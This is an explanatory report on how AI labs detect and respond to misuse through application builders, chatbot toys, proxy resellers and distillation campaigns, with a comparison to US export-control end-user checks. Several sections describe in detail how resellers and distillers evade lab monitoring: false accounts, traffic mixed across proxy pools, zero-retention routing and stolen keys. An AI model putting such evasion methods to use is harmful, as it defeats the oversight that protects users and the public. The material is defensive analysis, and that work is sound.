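These systems suit a bank that wants to watch its own employees. Anthropic developed its version with more than 100 large customers, including major US banks, which have trained staff who can sort the one real case from the eleven false ones. The systems would suit the homework app badly, because if nobody opens its complaints mailbox, the alerts are likely to go unread too. A builder that secretly resells access would learn from the alerts which of its customers needed to be more careful to avoid detection. The lab therefore needs to check who qualifies. Anthropic limits its temporary exemption mainly to eligible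 customers' internal business applications, though certain products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. A chat app for a million students would probably not qualify.

### Appeals

A builder that thinks a lab has made a mistake can ask it to reconsider. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures, and asks for the organisation's ID and an explanation of the activity. If OpenAI has limited a customer's access to a cyber-capable model, the customer can contact support to have access restored before the seven-day period ends. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned accounts, and members of an organisation it has put on hold can request a review.

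Developers can't easily appeal a warning without knowing what triggered it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer with the username sergeykomlev asks OpenAI to name the request that triggered a warning, the rule it broke and the reason for the classification. These details would help honest developers fix their apps and contest mistakes, but they would also show attackers what gets flagged, which may be why labs are reluctant to share them. Customers that use Private Safety Processing get more help, since they receive the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI the conversation. Anthropic advises builders to store an ID for every API call so they can find a particular request in their own records.

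A student whose identifier OpenAI blocks by mistake has almost no way to appeal to the lab. OpenAI can't reverse the block, and the student may not even know that the app uses OpenAI's model. The builder could give the student a new identifier, but a guilty student could also get one by opening a new account, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would tell the two cases apart.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of the appeals succeeded, and the overturned bans were equivalent to about 0.4% of all bans. The share of bans that were mistaken could be higher, because many people who lose an account unfairly don't appeal. The 11.4 million also includes accounts banned for reasons other than misuse, such as signing up from an unsupported country. Anthropic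 counts accounts and does not separate builders from people who chat with Claude directly. A mistaken ban on the homework app's account would therefore count as one, even though a million students would lose access.

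## What has happened when application builders failed to prevent misuse?

Some of the best-documented failures involve children's toys. A chatbot toy is usually a wrapper application inside a stuffed animal. A microphone picks up the child's question, the toymaker's server sends it to the model with instructions to answer like a friendly bear, and a speaker plays the reply. Several labs don't let young children use the labs' own chatbots, but their models reportedly power such toys.

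### The teddy bear that lost its model

The Singapore company FoloToy sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that let its owner choose among several AI models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default. Researchers tested Kumma and three other toys for *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), an annual toy safety report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and, in one conversation, asked the user which would be the most fun to explore.

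AFP dates PIRG's report to 13 November 2025. PIRG announced the next day that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy also withdrew all its AI toys.

OpenAI's suspension could fix only part of the problem. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the tips on finding knives, pills and matches came from another model available on the bear, made by the French lab Mistral. A lab can withdraw only its own model, so a builder with several suppliers can keep using models from the others.

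Kumma was back on sale before the end of November, after what FoloToy called a "full week of rigorous review". It's unclear which model the toy ran on. FoloToy's customer portal offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which suggested that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, but AFP found that FoloToy's website named ByteDance's Coze platform. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore thinks FoloToy could easily have opened a new account under another name. It could also have bought access through an intermediary.

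The bear had improved when PIRG tested it again in November 2026. It cut off inappropriate conversations even during long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The bad publicity and the suspension probably pushed FoloToy to act, although part of the improvement may have come simply from dropping GPT-4o.

### Toys that OpenAI could not trace, or did not stop

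PIRG also tested the Alilo Smart AI Bunny in 2025, and it too gave sexually explicit answers. OpenAI said it was investigating but had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article from December 2025. The bunny could still have used OpenAI's model. Alilo could have signed up with an unrelated email address or bought access from another company, and its name would then not appear in OpenAI's records.

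Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, PIRG found that the bunny's safeguards still failed as conversations went on. This time the bunny also told researchers where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. Daily Voice notes that Alilo markets the toy for children as young as three.

In November 2026, journalists from NBC News bought a plush cat called Pixie-Paw on Amazon. Its maker, Contixo, advertises it as "powered by ChatGPT technology". When the journalists asked about historical crimes, the cat described gang rape and mass executions in graphic detail. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to pull it from their online stores, while Amazon at first kept selling it. *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Amazon had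 also pulled it by 24 November, and that nobody had established the exact model version. Removing the listings did not take the cat away from families that had already bought it. OpenAI apparently took no public action.

The strongest response to the toys came from Amazon. On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, having counted over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) includes a statement from the campaign group Fairplay that by 2 December Amazon was well into removing most toys with chatbots. Fairplay said a few had been missed. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight affected brands, including Alilo and Contixo, and reports Amazon's statement that brands selling AI toys must have prior approval and meet extra safety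 requirements. Labs don't generally require that before an ordinary app launches. Amazon's job is also easier in one respect, since it can see the product's name, the age on the listing and often the model's name without reading any conversations.

### Signing up to build a toy

For a March 2026 report, PIRG's researchers tried to become developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic information, such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked what the researchers intended to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

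Anthropic's question did not stop the bear, and it didn't necessarily have to, because Anthropic allows products for minors if the builder adds safeguards. But Anthropic could at least use an honest answer to identify which accounts to check. R.J. Cross, who led the PIRG research, told Futurism that an AI company should want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children.

Google bans such products outright. Landymore reports that PIRG nevertheless found at least five AI toys advertised online as using Gemini. The claims may be false, but Google could have found them with an ordinary web search and asked the makers for their account details.

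### The candidate's chatbot

In January 2024, voters could talk to Dean.Bot, an imitation of Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A super PAC, a US political committee that can raise unlimited donations, hired the start-up Delphi to build it. Delphi used OpenAI's GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI suspends startup that used GPT-4 model to impersonate presidential candidate* (2024). The bot disclosed that it was an AI.

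The bot impersonating Dean Phillips lasted only a few days. GZERO Media reports that OpenAI shut it down and suspended the developer on a Friday, four days before the New Hampshire primary. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* attributes the ban to a Washington Post story about the super PAC and its links to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. There is no sign that the bot came back, and it would have been much less useful after the primary.

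OpenAI prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Its spokesperson told Reuters that Delphi, the bot's developer, was "knowingly violating" these rules, in a statement carried by Rappler. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that the bot was acceptable, according to NY1 (2024). Either way, OpenAI would probably have settled whether the bot was allowed before launch if it had asked what the product was for. Fourteen months earlier, it had stopped requiring developers to register their applications.

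Dean.Bot, the builder's own product, broke the rules, so a policy for dealing with bad users wouldn't have helped. Such a policy is meant for cases like a student using a homework app to write threats.

### Apps that hide from reviewers

Asking builders about their products works only if they tell the truth. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation that found a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps. These often posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. Under certain conditions, the apps instead opened a web page where people could turn uploaded photos into explicit images and videos. The network had been publishing apps for around a year, at times dozens a week.

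When someone installed one of these apps, it sent details such as the person's location and language to the operators' server, which then selected the innocent or the explicit version. One trigger for the explicit version was apparently arriving from a particular advertisement on Meta's platforms, so an Apple reviewer who downloaded the app directly would probably have seen only the workout coach.

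Apple responded by tightening its rules, although it had already banned pornographic apps and hidden features. Tsai argues that Apple's review process can't defend against this kind of bait-and-switch. The same trick would work against a lab that tested a builder's app before approving it. A lab whose own model made the images would have one advantage over Apple, because the requests would reach its servers whichever version of the app the reviewer had seen. WIRED's findings, as Tsai quotes them, don't identify the underlying model. If the operators ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no lab would have received any requests.

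### Claude and the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven used Anthropic's Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them, according to The Next Web (2026). Palantir was the application builder and the military was the end user.

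Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," he told Bloomberg. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had kept to the principle that a human makes the final decision.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. Someone who doesn't know how a model was used can't independently confirm that a human made a real decision rather than quickly approving a long list of targets. Amodei may well be right, but Anthropic would have to rely on the word of the military or Palantir.

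Nobody has publicly established that Claude contributed to the strike, so this is a documented failure of visibility, not of Palantir's misuse policy. The problem isn't limited to tiny companies with copied terms of service. Palantir is a large company with a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract for Maven, and Anthropic knew it was a customer.

Asking questions can also hurt a lab. If a customer treats a question about end use as a hostile act, the lab has a strong reason not to ask. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, alleged that Palantir told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputes this and says it discussed only routine technical matters with Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). Michael made the allegation in early March 2026, during a public dispute between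 Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether Anthropic could set contractual limits on military use.

### How common are violations?

Researchers have looked for violations more systematically among custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outsiders set up with their own instructions and publish through OpenAI. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 of them. Its examples of violations of OpenAI's policy include a gambling helper called Slot Machine Scout and an "Anti-Communist GPT". Whether the second is a violation is debatable, because discussing politics is not the same as running a campaign.

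*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, which are connections that let a GPT exchange data with an outside service. Several Actions collected passwords or other sensitive information, which OpenAI prohibits. Only 5.8% of all the Actions clearly disclosed the data they collected, but the others didn't necessarily break OpenAI's usage policy.

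Both studies are more than two years old, and custom GPTs should be easier to police than the homework app because they run on OpenAI's own site. Researchers can also find custom GPTs by browsing a store. The businesses that buy access through an API aren't publicly listed, so nobody outside the labs can randomly sample them to estimate what share break the rules.

The available figures on AI toys measure bad answers. Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the outputs in its tests inappropriate for children. Testers tend to ask about sensitive topics deliberately, so the share in ordinary play is probably lower. In PIRG's 2026 tests, two of the seven toys gave sexually explicit answers. Even if those seven had been a random sample, the share of all AI toys that give such answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

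### Who notices first?

| Product | Model | Who raised the problem | Lab's known response | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma teddy bear | GPT-4o by default, Mistral as an option | PIRG | OpenAI suspended the maker within about a day of the report | Yes, within weeks |
| Alilo bunny | Not confirmed | PIRG | OpenAI said it was investigating | Still on sale a year later |
| Pixie-Paw cat | "ChatGPT", version unknown | NBC News | None known | Not known; shops removed it |
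| Dean.Bot | GPT-4 | Washington Post | OpenAI suspended the developer within days of launch | No sign of it |
| Nudification network | Not known | WIRED | None known | Not known |
| Maven | Claude, among other tools | No misuse established | Anthropic said the use did not violate its policies | Does not apply |

Outsiders publicly raised the problem first in all five cases apart from Maven. These cases don't show how often labs catch problems themselves. Suppose that 100 apps have serious failures and journalists find five. The news would contain the same five cases whether labs had quietly shut down the other 95 or caught none of the 100. Failures that neither labs nor journalists notice are also missing from the news.

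The cases are better evidence about what labs overlook. Large online shops sold the toys, some of which were advertised using the name of a lab's model, and testers only had to buy one and talk to it to find the problem. OpenAI says it runs classifiers to help protect minors on its API. If Pixie-Paw used OpenAI's model, either those classifiers missed the problem or OpenAI had not yet acted on it when NBC called.

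OpenAI can act without waiting for a scandal. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, based on past experience, it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. But Musk also has his own AI company, xAI, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to examine this customer closely that it doesn't have with a plush toy maker.

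## How do resellers and proxy accounts hide the real user?

OpenAI could cut off Cursor because it knew who the customer was and who had bought the company. Some resellers, known as proxy services, hide this information from labs. They open accounts under false names, or use accounts that belong to someone else, and sell access to people the lab would turn away or charge more. The lab sees what looks like an ordinary customer's account. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations.

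Much of the demand comes from China, where OpenAI and Anthropic ban the use of their models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. The number is a rough estimate from one occupant, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Such resellers advertise openly on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram. They take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad. A lab can therefore find the sellers fairly easily but can't easily tell which accounts belong to them.

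### Who takes part, and why access is so cheap

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain with three levels. Suppliers sell accounts, or the phone numbers and payment cards needed to open them. The proxy operator runs a server that forwards customers' requests, and replaces accounts that the lab closes. The customers are students, professors, programmers, hobbyists, companies, application builders and smaller resellers. Most participants do only one or two of these jobs and never meet the rest. If a lab shuts down one operator, its suppliers and customers remain, and another operator can soon take its place.

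Customers often pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Okta, which sells login software, found operators using free credits that cloud companies give to new customers and start-ups. Others split a flat-rate subscription among several people, and some pay with stolen cards.

A proxy can also send a customer's request to a cheaper model and pass off the answer as coming from the one the customer paid for. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity institute. On a medical test, what the proxies sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, compared with 84% for the official version.

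The operator can also save and sell every question and answer. Qian reports that some Chinese developers consider this the real source of profit, though she could not verify how common the practice was. The founders of the homework app might use a gateway that charges a fifth of the usual price without realising that it is a proxy service, or that its operator could sell their students' conversations.

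No one knows how large the market is. Okta found two services that had accidentally exposed their user counts, both under 1,000. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) covers 100 services, 40% of which accept cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, which traces such payments, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after a US lab launches a model, but it could not confirm why.

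### What the lab loses

Technically, a lawful gateway works much like a proxy service, since both forward other people's requests under their own accounts. But the lab knows what the gateway does and has agreed to supply it. The lab can ask who sent a particular request, and the gateway can forward a safety identifier for each user. A concealed reseller has no reason to answer truthfully and can make up the identifiers.

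| | Lawful gateway | Concealed resale | Stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Lab knows the gateway, which can name the builder | Lab has a false or borrowed name | Lab knows the key's owner, who is not the user |
| Purpose | Gateway can ask the builder | Lab has to guess from the traffic | Lab has to notice that the traffic doesn't fit the owner's business |
| Blocking one user | Possible if the builder and gateway send identifiers | Lab can close the account, which cuts off everyone who shares it until the reseller replaces it | Lab can cancel the key, which also interrupts the owner's service |

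Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account turned out to belong to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using it, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Only one of them had written the application. Closing the account would cut off all of them, and the customer Anthropic was worried about could buy access from someone else.

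A lab may not learn what an account is being used for even if it can read all of its prompts and conversations. A Chinese app studio used resold access to build more than 20 dating apps, in which Claude played characters who claimed to be real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

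Resellers can also use zero data retention, a privacy term that hospitals and banks want, to hide their customers. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through Anthropic's zero-retention partners.

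Concealed resale is not always a crime. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* separates credit card theft, which is illegal, from conduct that may only violate a provider's terms of service. Feldman and colleagues describe the sale of American models to China as illegal. Qian notes that most transfer stations also break Chinese rules requiring AI services to register, but that small ones usually go unpunished.

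### The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026

Some customers use proxy services to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending one model many questions and training another on its answers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives a lawful example, in which Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its own best model into smaller ones. Anthropic objects to companies that distill models secretly, on a large scale and without permission.

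In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs mostly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools.

The distillers got access through proxy services with accounts spread across Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

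The numbers have grown a lot since then. In September, Anthropic reported on seven Chinese labs:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
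| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The rows cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable, and some of the growth may come from better detection. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The September figure is more than five times as high, although it covers some of the same months.

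Anthropic slowed Alibaba down by closing a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a lab can't assume that all traffic from one proxy network comes from one organisation.

### Why reviewing one account at a time misses them

Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 700 each, which a programmer who uses Claude all day could easily reach in a few weeks. The requests look normal too. In one example from Anthropic, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A reviewer who saw only that conversation would reasonably dismiss it.

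The pattern appears only across accounts. Anthropic saw variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from similar details and from traces of the infrastructure it used, then confirmed that the timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

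Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. This works well against distillation, which needs a very large number of requests, but less well against a single person who splits a dangerous project into a few dozen innocent-looking questions and sends them through several proxy accounts. Qian points out that such requests form a much fainter pattern than bulk traffic. In the homework app, a hundred misusers would already be hard to find under one key. If they bought access from a proxy network, their questions could be spread across thousands of accounts and mixed with everyone else's.

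### Claude under another name

Sometimes the end user doesn't know about the resale either. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar.

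One of Moonshot's customers, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer didn't know that Claude was involved and could have read only Moonshot's misuse policy, so Anthropic's usage policy could hardly have deterred them.

MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect users' conversations for training. That seems plausible, since a company that wanted to make money from resale would have little reason to leave out its own models.

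### Stolen keys

A stolen API key hides a user especially well because the account has a real owner, a valid payment method and a history of normal use. Anthropic says proxy services often use keys stolen from companies and individuals.

Thieves also use such keys for their own attacks. Anthropic describes a group of hackers who stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The company that owned the key had apparently done nothing wrong.

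If a thief sold the homework app's key to a proxy service, the founders would pay for the strangers' requests, and they or their gateway would receive any warning about misuse. Builders can reduce this risk by watching for sudden jumps in their bills and by replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire after a short time. Okta, which sells software that issues temporary credentials, recommends them and calls permanent keys "the currency of the gray market". Its advice is sound, because a reseller can't do much with a credential that stops working the same day.

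### How reliable are the accusations?

Most of the evidence about distillation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports export controls and cites the campaigns as an argument for them. It has described its evidence publicly, but outsiders can't inspect the traffic. Its counts of exchanges are probably more reliable than its claims about who was behind them, since it can count requests in its own records but has to infer who sent them through a proxy. It is harder still to determine how much the copying improved any particular Chinese model.

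DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly, or to journalists, when the news site TechInformed covered the February accusations. In September, China's commerce ministry responded to an advisory from several US agencies, but not to Anthropic's report. The ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common and neutral, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common. A general defence of the technique doesn't address the main dispute, which is about the fake accounts and the lack of permission.

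The US government has made at least one accusation that Anthropic's published findings don't clearly support. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published two months later, doesn't mention Fable and describes traffic that went mostly to its Opus models.

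Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that it is unfair for Washington to call it fair use when US labs train on the world's writing, but an attack when Chinese labs train on US models' outputs. Even if she is right, a lab still has reason to care about concealed resale, because the same false accounts that serve a Chinese AI company can serve someone who wants help with a weapon.

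### Going after the sellers

Feldman and colleagues argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. Just Security, a law and policy journal, has published a proposal to use trade restrictions and financial sanctions against the companies responsible for distillation. But companies named in a rule can easily get around it if they can act through others, as MiniMax did with its shell company. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, therefore wants policy to cover the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers.

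Other businesses that serve resellers can also act against them, though they don't always agree to. Okta reported one proxy service to Cloudflare, whose network helped hide where the service's website was hosted. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the site but, as of 16 July 2026, had declined to act against a second web address the service used.

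## How do export controls verify end users, and could labs do the same?

Concealed resale works because labs often have to rely on customers to say who they are. Exporters have the same problem with front companies. US law deals with it through a series of checks, most before the goods leave and a few after they arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these checks for goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department has its own programme for weapons.

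### A shipment of AI servers

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell servers full of advanced AI chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia.

The manufacturer first finds the servers' code on BIS's list of controlled goods. The code and the destination together determine whether the sale needs a licence. This sale needs one under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, introduced a licence requirement for sending such chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

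The manufacturer then checks everyone involved in the sale against government lists. Companies on BIS's Entity List need a licence for goods that others can often buy freely, but a listing is not a complete ban. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei. BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The Trump administration presents this drop as the end of "rubber-stamping". Whether or not that is fair, the effect of a listing depends on who reviews the applications.

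The next check is ownership, because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties together hold at least 50% (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025). If one listed company owned 30% of the Malaysian buyer and another owned 20%, the rule would apply.

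BIS suspended the rule for all countries that November, after a trade agreement with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it until 10 January 2027. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that during the suspension, the list-based restrictions apply only to the listed companies and addresses themselves. The controls on AI chips have a separate ownership test, based on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

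The buyer may also have to sign an end-user statement. In it, the buyer names the final user, describes what the goods are for and promises not to pass them on in breach of the rules. A dishonest buyer can easily sign one, but it gives officials specific claims to check later.

For some AI chips, the government now wants to know about the buyer's customers too. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case. To qualify, exporters must identify their customers' remote end users in certain countries, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access. Banks use the same term for checking who their clients are.

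BIS then reviews the licence application with other departments. It processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. Before BIS decides, it can order a pre-licence check, in which an official visits the buyer to confirm that the business is genuine. After delivery, it can order a post-shipment verification, in which an official checks that the servers are there and that the buyer is using them as declared. BIS calls both visits end-use checks.

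### How often do officials visit?

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, or about one for every 565 licence applications. The other 1,786 took place after shipment. BIS export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks.

BIS makes few visits in China relative to the number of US exports there. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks on China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against almost 1.8 million exports, or about one check per 10,000 exports. The ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because many exports are ordinary goods that don't need inspection and BIS tries to choose risky ones to check.

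But BIS hasn't been choosing which shipments to check very systematically. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, found through interviews that most of the specialists who choose the shipments did not know about or use the bureau's main targeting guidelines. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The specialists relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets to work through millions of shipping records.

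BIS also lost track of checks it had already approved. Of the 642 post-shipment checks on China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open at the time of the audit, and officials had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list, so those companies' later licence applications might not have received extra scrutiny. Managers learned about the backlog from the audit. The case software can't send reminders, so someone has to look through the checks one by one. The backlog resembles the homework app's unread complaints mailbox, although BIS has hundreds of employees and a legal duty to enforce the rules.

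More money may help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts the bureau's defence-related work at $239 million, about twice the 2024 figure. That total also covers licensing and investigations, so it doesn't show what one visit costs.

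Who makes the visit also matters. To check foreign buyers of firearms, BIS relies partly on staff from the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO found that without guidance for these staff, BIS couldn't be reasonably sure that they were qualified or impartial. A lab would have the same problem if it asked salespeople to inspect their own customers.

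### What do the visits find?

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or the officer couldn't find it.

The State Department checks weapons exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. In fiscal year 2025, the programme began checks on more than 390 export authorisations or applications in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

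| Programme | Period | Checks | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, checks related to Russia or Belarus | Fiscal years 2022–2023 | 676 | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |
| State Department, Blue Lantern | Fiscal year 2025 | Over 350 | 27% | Counts refusals as unfavourable |

Blue Lantern seems to find violations nearly five times as often as BIS, but much of the gap comes from how the two programmes label results. Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result and occurred in 55 of roughly 95 cases. BIS would rate such a case as unverified. Adding BIS's two bad ratings together brings its figure to about 20%.

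Neither figure estimates how often buyers divert goods, because both agencies look for suspicious cases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable. The choice of cases may also explain part of the programme's improvement since then.

A penalty often comes years after a bad result. In the period the Russia audit covered, BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General says such cases generally take four to five years.

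The State Department has a similar problem with arms that the US government itself transfers to other countries. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by recipients. State had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Many of the others may not have been serious enough to report, but GAO found that in most cases State couldn't show it had decided whether they were.

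A lab could act much faster than BIS. If a builder refuses to answer questions, the lab can restrict the builder's access the same day, while BIS can't switch off a server in Malaysia. But the lab loses this advantage if it doesn't record the refusal and follow up on it.

### Buyers vetted in advance

Under the validated end user programme, the US government vets a buyer once, and suppliers can then ship approved goods to it without a separate licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) opened the programme to data centres in certain countries, so that trusted ones could get AI chips faster. Applicants had to meet "detailed and verifiable criteria".

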